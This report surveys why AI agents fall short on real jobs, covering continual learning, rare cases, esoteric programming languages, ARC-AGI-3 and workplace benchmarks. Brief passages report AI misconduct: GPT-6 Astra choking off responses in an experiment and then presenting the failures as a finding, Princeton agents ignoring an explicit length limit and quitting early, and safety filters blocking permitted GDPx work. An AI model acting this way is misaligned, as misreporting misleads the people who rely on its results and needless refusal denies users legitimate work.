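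Experts disagree about how hard the problem is. In a discussion reported by Second Thoughts, participants broadly agreed that learning and memory were among the biggest barriers, and expected that overcoming them would take significant changes to how models are built. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful. Some of the experts interviewed by Britain's AI Security Institute thought that AI couldn't automate most mental work without continual learning (improving through experience after release).

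In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) notes that developers were paying other companies to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this spending would make little sense if models were close to learning as people do, because they could pick up such skills at work. This is reasonable evidence about the models of 2025, but weaker evidence about what is possible. Even a model that learned well on the job might be cheaper to train once in Excel than to teach again at every company, which is much the same reason people go to school before they start work.

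### Longer contexts and changing weights

One substitute for learning is to put six months of emails, notes and corrections into the model's context. This can work well for facts. If someone has written down that a gauge sticks, the model only has to read it. Models can also pick up a pattern from a few examples in their context, which is a form of learning even though the weights don't change.

A model's context can contain only what somebody recorded, so it leaves out a mechanic's ability to recognize a fault by its sound and anything the engineers forgot to mention. The model also has to find the relevant passage and apply it correctly every time, which the models in AA-Briefcase often failed to do. A model with fifty repair reports in its context has to work out what they imply each time, whereas a person who has handled the same kind of repair fifty times no longer needs to look up the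 procedure.

Training the model on its experience would address some of this, but it creates practical problems. Sean Goedecke asks what a company should do when a better model comes out, because whatever the old one learned about the company's code is in its weights and probably won't transfer. He compares this to hiring a new, smarter engineer every six months. He also thinks making the learning automatic is harder than making it continuous.

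### Supplying the missing context

To test whether missing information explains a failure, an evaluator can give the model the information and see whether it then succeeds. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) did this in *τ-Knowledge* with customer service at an invented bank, whose rules no model could have learned in training.

The bank has 698 documents, which describe its products, its internal procedures and some of the tools staff can use. An agent has to find these tools in the documents before it can use them. In each of the 97 tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but under the bank's rules the agent has to cancel it instead.

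When agents had to search for the rules themselves, the best result in March 2026 was 25.5%, by GPT-5.2. When the researchers instead gave each agent exactly the documents the task required, the best result was 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5, which had done about as well as GPT-5.2 when searching. Supplying the documents therefore removed about a fifth of the failures, lowering the failure rate from 74.5% to 60.3%.

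The length of the material can't explain the remaining failures. A task required an average of 18.6 documents of about 280 tokens each, or some 5,200 tokens in total, which is a small fraction of what these models can read at once. Shi and colleagues attribute these failures to the difficulty of reasoning about complicated rules that depend on one another while the customer's accounts change. Two reviewers checked that each task could be solved with the supplied documents alone, but the study gives no success rate for people, who might also find the rules hard to apply.

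The experiment also included information that documents can't supply, because the simulated customer reveals it only in response to what the agent does. For instance, the customer might mention finding one card in a jacket pocket only after the agent has frozen all three. The researchers found that some models settled on an early guess about what the customer wanted when they should have asked, so a failure to seek information may explain part of the remaining 60%.

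### What memory systems achieved in 2026

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, used the same bank to test whether an agent could learn from experience while its weights stayed fixed. They work for a company that sells the memory system they tested. Agents attempted each of the 97 tasks four times. After an attempt, the agent could write a short rule for handling that situation and search these rules in later attempts. The baseline agent could search all the bank's documents but kept no memory between attempts.

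When the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, the success rate of Mistral Large, a model that companies can run on their own computers, rose to 1.6 times the baseline. When an agent that failed also received the correct sequence of actions, Mistral Large reached 2.6 times the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. These averages include the first attempt, when the memory was still empty. If Sonnet 5 succeeded on 24.8% of first attempts, it must have averaged about 45% on the other three attempts.

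So a simple memory can produce substantial learning from the kind of feedback a workplace provides. The rules are also in ordinary language that another model can read, which answers part of Goedecke's objection. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it used the rules Sonnet 5 had collected, and Sonnet 5's rose by 7 points when it used Mistral Large's rules.

However, repeating each task with the same customer and the same problem made the test easier, because an agent could succeed by remembering a specific solution. An employee usually has to apply what they learned from one customer to a different one. Even so, Mistral Large solved only 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without a memory. The system allowed one rule per attempt, which may be too little for a task with many steps, and the agent had to decide to search for it. Tablan and colleagues also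 cite research in which repeatedly summarising memories lost 60% of the facts.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) requires agents to apply experience to new jobs. It has 120 series of five related jobs, written by more than 50 professionals. In one series, the agent compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a bug, repairs it, checks the security of the result and writes a notice for customers. An agent must pass each job to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, completed 47.7% of the jobs, and all five jobs in 23.3% of the series, when it could revise its work once after feedback.

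These low figures don't necessarily show that agents can't learn on the job, because an agent that fails one job never reaches the later ones, and those count as failures too. An agent that learned nothing but had a 75% chance of passing any job it reached would complete all five jobs in 0.75⁵ = 24% of series, and would complete 46% of jobs overall. Opus 5's results are very close to both figures. Grading is also strict, because a job has about 27 criteria on average and missing one means failing the job.

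The researchers didn't run a comparison with agents whose memory is wiped before each series, which they note would be needed to isolate the effect of learning. The closest evidence comes from six models they tested in two harnesses. With feedback, these models completed an average of 28.2% of jobs in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The gap may be partly due to how each harness keeps and reuses experience, but the two differ in other ways as well.

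### Facts that no benchmark contains

These tests can't show how much of a real job depends on things that nobody recorded, because a fact has to be written down before it can be included in a benchmark. They can measure how well models find, combine and apply recorded information. Adding a simulated colleague who answers questions doesn't solve this, because someone has to write what the colleague knows.

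A trial in a real company could measure how much missing information contributes to agents' failures. One group of agents would get all the files that employees can see. Another would get the same files and an hour a day to question an experienced employee. New hires would do the same work under both conditions. If the hour helped agents and people about equally, and agents with that help did as well as people with it, missing information would be a good explanation of the agents' earlier failures. If the hour helped people much more, the agents' main problem would be asking the right questions or using the answers.

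## The long tail of unusual cases

The long tail consists of the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of all cases. At a factory, for example, most pump failures have one of a few common causes, such as a worn seal, but others have causes that turn up once in years, such as a bird's nest in an intake or a mislabelled drum of oil. Even an employee who has read every file and questioned every colleague will meet cases that nobody at the factory has seen before. If models can handle only what is common in their training data, they will do well on average but fail on these rare cases.

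People use the term for three different problems.

| What is rare | Example | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The birthday of a little-known engineer | Looking it up |
| A combination of familiar parts | A short trip on which the vehicle itself is needed at the other end | Reasoning from the purpose of the trip |
| The rules of a situation | A control panel with no labels and no manual | Trying things out |

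A model can't deduce the engineer's birthday by reasoning. But it could in principle work out an unfamiliar combination from parts it knows, or learn how the panel works by pressing buttons.

### How quickly the unseen cases run out

Suppose a company has sorted a log of a million cases by kind, and 20,000 of them are of a kind that appears only once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next case will be of a kind not yet in the log:

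*n*₁ / *N* = 20,000 / 1,000,000 = 2%

Here *N* is the number of cases and *n*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. The formula works because the next case should be much like one picked at random from the log. If we removed a random case, its kind would be missing from the rest of the log only if no other case matched it, which is true of 2% of cases.

If 2% of cases are of an unseen kind, a job involving 50 cases has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of including at least one.

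More data reduces the unseen share, but how fast depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose the *k*-th commonest kind has a frequency proportional to *k*^(−*a*), where *a* is greater than 1. After *N* cases, the log will contain most of the kinds common enough to have been expected at least once, which are roughly the first *N*^(1/*a*) kinds. Adding up the frequencies of all the others gives

unseen share ∝ *N*^(−(*a* − 1)/*a*)

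Halving the unseen share therefore takes 2^(*a*/(*a* − 1)) times as much data. That is 4 times as much if *a* is 2, and 32 times if *a* is 1.25, where the tail is heavier. The table starts from the company's log.

| Unseen share | Cases needed if *a* = 2 | Cases needed if *a* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1% | 4 million | 32 million |
| 0.2% | 100 million | 100 billion |

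When the tail is heavy, collecting more cases soon becomes impractical. The figures also depend on what counts as a kind. If the company files birds' nests and wasps' nests separately, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise, even though the pumps have not changed.

### Facts that appear only once

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used the same estimate in 2024 to explain why language models invent facts. Margondai and colleagues cite their result as a reason to think that such errors are not incidental. The argument runs roughly as follows:

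1. Some facts follow no pattern, such as what a particular person ate on a particular day. Knowing many of them doesn't help anyone guess another.
2. Suppose 20% of the statements of this kind in the training text report a fact that appears only once there. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of the statements in further text from the same source would report facts that the training text lacks.
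3. A calibrated model gives statements probabilities that match how often they occur. It therefore gives a total probability of about 20% to statements of facts it has never seen.
4. The model can't tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones that sound just as plausible. Nearly all the unseen "facts" it writes will therefore be false.

A calibrated model would therefore invent facts of this kind at least about 20% of the time, apart from some small corrections. This bound applies to a model that writes freely in the style of its training text. It doesn't apply to facts that follow a rule, such as sums, and a model can still look a fact up or admit that it doesn't know.

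Models often guess when they don't know an answer, and Margondai and colleagues cite later work that attributes this to training and tests that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average. Deducting a quarter of a point for wrong answers would lower that average to −0.19, making "I don't know" the better answer. Rare facts are probably the easiest unusual cases to fix, as long as they are recorded somewhere the model can search.

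### Why an unseen case need not be a failure

The Good-Turing estimate measures how often unseen kinds of cases come up, but a model can succeed on a kind it has never seen. For example, there are about 81 trillion pairs of seven-digit numbers, and almost none appear together in any training text, but a model that has learned how to add can add them. If *u* is the share of cases that are of an unseen kind and *q* is the model's failure rate on those cases, then failures on unseen kinds make up *u* × *q* of all cases. If *u* is 2% and *q* is 10%, that is only 0.2%. According to the table, reducing *u* itself to 0.2% would take 100 to 100,000 times as much data.

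Developers of driverless cars have discussed the long tail more than almost anyone. Someone who drives 600,000 miles in a lifetime (12,000 miles a year for 50 years) has about a 6% chance of meeting a situation that arises once in ten million miles, but will usually cope if they do. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, so they would have met the same situation about 27 times.

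Over those miles, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026). But on 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways, because several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, and its cars kept running on city streets. A fleet can therefore be much safer than people on average and still misread a scene that almost any driver would understand. Waymo's cars are not language models, but they show that a system with vast experience still has to generalise.

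Researchers disagree about how well language models generalise. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and their answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the field in this way. Three tests from 2026 provide evidence about how well models generalise.

### Obscure programming languages

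*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on problems they could already solve, but in programming languages they had hardly seen. The benchmark, first released in March, has 80 short problems, from adding two whole numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. Models had to solve them in five esoteric languages, which programmers invented for amusement. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and change their values. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, has about 685,000 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare.

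The best models solved every problem in Python. In the esoteric languages, the five models tested scored between 0% and 11.2%, even with access to each language's documentation. GPT-5.4 scored the 11.2% in Befunge-98, a language whose programs are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the results of running it. No model solved a problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels. Showing models three solved examples raised their scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

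Sharma and Chopra argue that the cause is scarcity of training data, not difficulty. Models have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries, so difficulty alone doesn't push scores close to zero. Models also do well in Rust, which is less common than Python but far from obscure. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, which Sharma and Chopra group as the scarcest languages, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's first attempts were invalid code that never ran. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid but often did the wrong thing.

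This shows that the problems weren't too hard, but the languages may have been. Their designers made them awkward on purpose, which Sharma and Chopra name as an important reason for the low scores. The scores also don't closely follow how rare each language is. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has only 86 projects on GitHub, fewer than Whitespace with 125. They also did better in Shakespeare than in Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra accept that establishing the cause would require an experiment with an invented language, keeping the complexity of its syntax constant while varying how much of it a model saw in training.

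The project's web page, EsoLang-Bench, at first listed the best coding agent at 13.8% on Brainfuck. The results changed in June, when Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let agents run their programs without limit, keep files from one problem to the next and submit up to three answers per problem. They left out Unlambda because it ran too slowly. The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved.

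| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, very high effort | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 |

GPT-5.4 had scored 0% in the programming language Whitespace when it couldn't experiment freely. Whitespace was just as rare in June, so scarce training data was not a firm limit on what the model could do.

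The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 directly and instead wrote Python programs that generated the code. On one problem, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes and passed every test. The generator keeps track of which memory cell holds what, which is easy to get wrong by hand. When the researchers banned this method, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, so the benefit came from working in a familiar language.

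Telling weaker agents about the method hardly helped them. With a small library of working Python tools that contained no solutions, Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53. Haiku 4.5 rose only from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini apparently couldn't build the tools themselves but could use them, while Haiku couldn't use them effectively.

The six agents scored within 7 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to well-known Python projects, but 88 points apart on the esoteric languages. Few companies need Brainfuck, but many have in-house languages and configuration formats that appear in no public code. An agent chosen for its score on ordinary repairs could do much worse than expected on these.

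### Walking to the car wash

Many people have tested a question similar to Metz's story about the repair shop. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a post on the social network Mastodon. The writer wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. Cars, car washes and short walks are all familiar, but in most questions about short trips, the traveller doesn't need the car at the destination.

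In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to models in early 2026 and made them choose between walking and driving. On the first attempt, 42 of the 53 wrongly said to walk. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, 5 were right every time, 33 were never right and 15 gave mixed answers. People did better, with 71.5% of 10,000 online respondents correctly saying to drive. Two Perplexity models chose driving on the first attempt for the wrong reason. They reasoned that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than the car would.

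*The Model Says Walk* (2026) provides evidence that most models have learned that a car has to be at the car wash, even though they answer that one should walk there. It measured the probabilities that seven open-weight models gave to walking and driving when the car wash was 100 metres away. Six favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question, with average odds between about 9 to 1 and about a million to 1. Across three scenarios of this type, these six models answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly. But when the researchers hid the distance, made it neutral or contradicted it, every model's probabilities shifted towards driving, which would be unlikely if the models hadn't learned that the car was needed. Changing the goal had smaller and less consistent effects.

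The distance at which models changed their answers supports the same conclusion. As the car wash got further away, the six models eventually switched to driving, but only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their answers behaved as if they combined a strong preference for walking short distances, which faded as the distance grew, with a weaker preference for driving because the car had to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, because the stated distance outweighs the unstated need to bring the car. The error comes as much from common cases as from the rare one, since models have learned from many ordinary questions that short trips are for walking, and they apply this even when the trip requires the car.

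If a model has the knowledge, a better prompt should bring it out. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials after a short prompt that told it how to structure its reasoning. When the same instructions were placed inside the kind of long prompt that commercial products use, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another. The test set-up can also change which models appear to do well. GPT-OSS-120B, the seventh model in *The Model Says Walk*, preferred driving in all six phrasings but was right in only one of ten attempts in Wunderlich's test.

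Newer models did not all answer correctly at first. Wunderlich's company, Opper, which sells access to many models, later polled 35 of them. According to Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 said to walk and 12 said to drive. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both chose driving in another Opper poll, but GPT-5.5 chose walking in a smaller Opper poll. These are single answers, and they are little evidence of how GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2 would respond. The question is also now so well known that a developer could easily train a model to answer it without improving the model on similar questions. A fair test would use new questions each time, in which a stated detail suggests one answer and an unstated requirement suggests the other.

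### Games whose rules nobody explains

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests whether a model can cope when it doesn't know the rules. Each game uses a 64 by 64 grid with up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

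The designers also tried to make each game new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the designers deliberately gave the private ones different mechanics.

The score depends on how efficiently a model plays. If a person completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

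*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%, after which the test ends the attempt. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total, so a model that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. At release, the best model scored 0.5%. People can solve all the games in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

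ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts from spring 2026, when both models still scored below 0.5%. The models often noticed what an action did nearby but formed a false idea of how the whole game worked.

Scores then rose fast. The table combines figures from ARC Prize, The Decoder and Faisal. The provider's settings preserve a model's reasoning between moves, unlike the standard harness.

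| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* reports a score of 97.7% for Fable 5.2, probably achieved with Anthropic's own settings. The same model can score 50% or 97% on the same games, so most remaining failures in the standard harness come from losing track of earlier work rather than from failing to cope with unknown rules.

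ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, run with its provider's settings, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used that to plan. In a harness that let it run code, it built a small set of programs for each game, including one that found a path through a maze and another that predicted where guards would move. The agents that generated Brainfuck from Python similarly turned an unfamiliar problem into one they could handle with familiar tools. GPT-6 Astra's best run, however, cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while people received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

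A less flattering explanation is that the games were no longer unfamiliar. A developer can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on them until little in the test is new. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. For example, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's number-to-colour code although the prompt never mentioned it.

For ARC-AGI-3, the best evidence of this kind concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic finished after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game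 that combined rules in a less familiar way. That is what one would expect if training had covered more of the common kinds of puzzle without greatly improving the model's ability to handle new ones. However, Witness is only one benchmark, and the test came before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

The rise probably comes partly from practice on similar puzzles and partly from better reasoning. Only the most capable models have closed the gap. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, but only 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in October. Smaller models also struggled with esoteric languages.

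ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because its games have fixed rules and a definite goal. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The games are also safe to experiment in. A player can learn what a key does by pressing it and, in some games, undo the move, but testing an unlabelled control panel in a factory this way would be risky.

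## How models do on real jobs

Most of the tests described so far concentrate on one source of difficulty, but paid work usually combines several. A project can take days, the brief leaves out a lot, only the client knows some of the facts, and something unusual often comes up. Somebody also has to accept the result. A client can reject a product video over a wrong logo, even if the video would score 95% on a checklist.

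Even email has some of these difficulties. In 2025, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails when the best models could do about half of all hour-long software tasks. Models already wrote well enough, but a reply about a possible job depends on whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free, and a follow-up may depend on an unrecorded conversation. Access to a calendar solves a small part of this. Recording people's conversations would solve more, but it would considerably reduce their privacy.

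### Freelance projects

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on projects that freelancers have already completed for pay, in fields such as game development and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with the freelancer's. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

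Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work* describes the first results, from October 2025. An agent from the Chinese start-up Manus did best of the six, with an automation rate of 2.5%. The agents earned $1,810 of a possible $143,991. The July 2026 results are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November 2026 results are from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

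| Results published | Best agent | OpenAI model tested |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, 2.5% | GPT-5, 1.7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% | GPT-5.5, 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 41.3% | GPT-6 Astra, about 21% |

Some of the rise came from better harnesses, which the July agents also had. But the models matter too, since Fable 5 did more than twice as well as GPT-5.5 in the same round. Fable 5.2 still falls short of the professional on most projects. A second freelancer would probably not score 100% either, because competent people often dislike each other's work. In METR's merge study, for example, maintainers would have accepted only 68% of changes that their own projects had merged years before.

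According to a reader's comment under *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), 45.6% of the early failures were below professional standard, and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. The incomplete or malformed ones should be easier to eliminate, because an agent can discover that a video file won't open by trying to open it, but has no equally simple way of finding out that the video looks amateurish.

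### Work from more than 50 industries

Freelance projects are work that a client can hand off with a brief and some files. In July 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published a broader test, using assignments from working professionals in more than 50 industries. The agents completed about one in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026) reports that the models scored below 25%.

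Yiyou Sun, a core author of the benchmark, said the team wanted to test predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. The result shows that this had not happened by July. It is weaker evidence about 2027, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in the next four months. An average over 50 industries can also hide how the completed work is distributed. The same average could result if agents completed a quarter of the work in every industry, which would leave most jobs in place, or all of the work in a quarter of the industries, which would replace the workers there.

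Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* against trying to represent the whole economy. They expect AI's effects to concentrate in a few fields, so their benchmark covers 11, including chip design, law, finance and software engineering. Fourteen specialist companies helped make its 206 tasks. In one, the agent works on an invented private equity deal and has to find the facts in about 2,000 files. When the benchmark came out on 2 November, the best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, though those models may well have been able to do the blocked work.

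The best score on this benchmark at its launch was 12%, while the best on the Remote Labor Index that month was 41.3%. Both figures depend on which jobs the designers chose and how strict the graders were, so neither measures the share of real work that models can do.

Models look much more capable on an earlier benchmark, OpenAI's GDPval. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, with little visible effect on the economy. GDPval puts all the necessary details in the prompt. GPT-5.2 completed only 25.5% of tasks in the invented bank described earlier, where it had to search for the rules. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, but much of a junior employee's job consists of finding the kind of information that GDPval includes in the prompt.

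### What investment bankers would accept

Results on BankerToolBench, a benchmark from April 2026, depend heavily on what counts as "acceptable". Its 100 tasks take a banker five hours on average and up to 21, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. Agents search company filings and market data, then produce the spreadsheets, slides and memos that a junior banker would hand to a supervisor. Bankers wrote about 150 criteria for each task. A model grades the work and agrees with human reviewers 88.2% of the time, slightly more often than two human reviewers agree with each other.

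Bankers who reviewed the AI's work considered none of it ready to send to a client. They thought 13% needed light edits, 19% moderate changes and 41% major rework, and that 27% was unusable. More than half still said they would use it as a starting point. Such work can be useful to someone who knows how to fix it, but sending it on unread can be dangerous.

The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 16% of tasks on a single attempt. Over three attempts, it passed 23% at least once and 13% every time. If each attempt at every task had an independent 16% chance of passing, those figures would have been 41% and 0.4%. GPT-5.4 could evidently do a few tasks almost every time and had little chance on most others, so a bank would gain little by running it again and more by learning which tasks it can do reliably.

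### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. The advantage is that the judges need the work and know exactly what they expect of a colleague. In February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate some of his own tasks, and AI failed all of them. Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

Hong, Burnham and Bye then turned the idea into a larger test with five categories of employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The work is scored against a list of criteria, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it.

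A model that scores 65% may have done less than two-thirds of the work, because the criteria it missed may be the hard ones. Models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' responses so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a reader who saw only the final report could easily have believed.

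In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's charts to imitate, but produced one with too much information. A human designer made a simple chart from the same request. Models generally did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks.

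Epoch AI removed one task from the test after Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test focused on what models still can't do, but the average score then understates progress because it leaves out work that models have already taken over.

### Two research papers

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August 2026, a team based at Princeton University gave agents a much larger job. The team asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions and write their own papers. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the results in training or found them online.

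The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The Princeton team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs to find out what had gone wrong:

- The agents proposed research directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data.
- They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course after that.
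- Their own AI reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.
- They ignored explicit rules, including a limit on the length of the paper.
- They finished hours early with more than half of their budget for AI calls unspent, though they had instructions to use it.

These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. Still, a reviewer's preference can't explain why the agents ignored a length limit or left money unspent. The later success of Claude Opus 5.5 in *TasteVal* doesn't contradict this result, because that test gave the model a measurable target. The Princeton agents had to decide for themselves whether a direction was worth pursuing, and they decided too quickly.

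### Inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish data on how their own staff use agents. The staff need the results of this work, which isn't true of benchmark tasks. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of work. Most of the rates below are OpenAI's own, and those for technical questions and building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

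| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Models struggle with inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users, probably because an agent has to understand how a change will affect a large system that few people outside the company have seen. An agent that monitors a training run, by contrast, mostly reads records it already has. The difficulty with serving code doesn't fit well with the idea that models fail mainly where success is hard to measure, since engineers can test whether such code works and how fast it runs.

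For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Fuzzy tasks are the most likely to have uncertain outcomes, so the results probably describe the work that is easier to check. People had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours over the previous six months. For its November report, OpenAI changed its method to count what agents did on their own.

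OpenAI's researchers say that agents lack research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth testing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that some researchers also complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. According to TechRadar, agents also struggle to plan experiments, write good software and produce reliable results. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

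Despite these failures, 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the latest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. An agent that fails at half of its longer assignments can still save a lot of time if its user notices the failures quickly.

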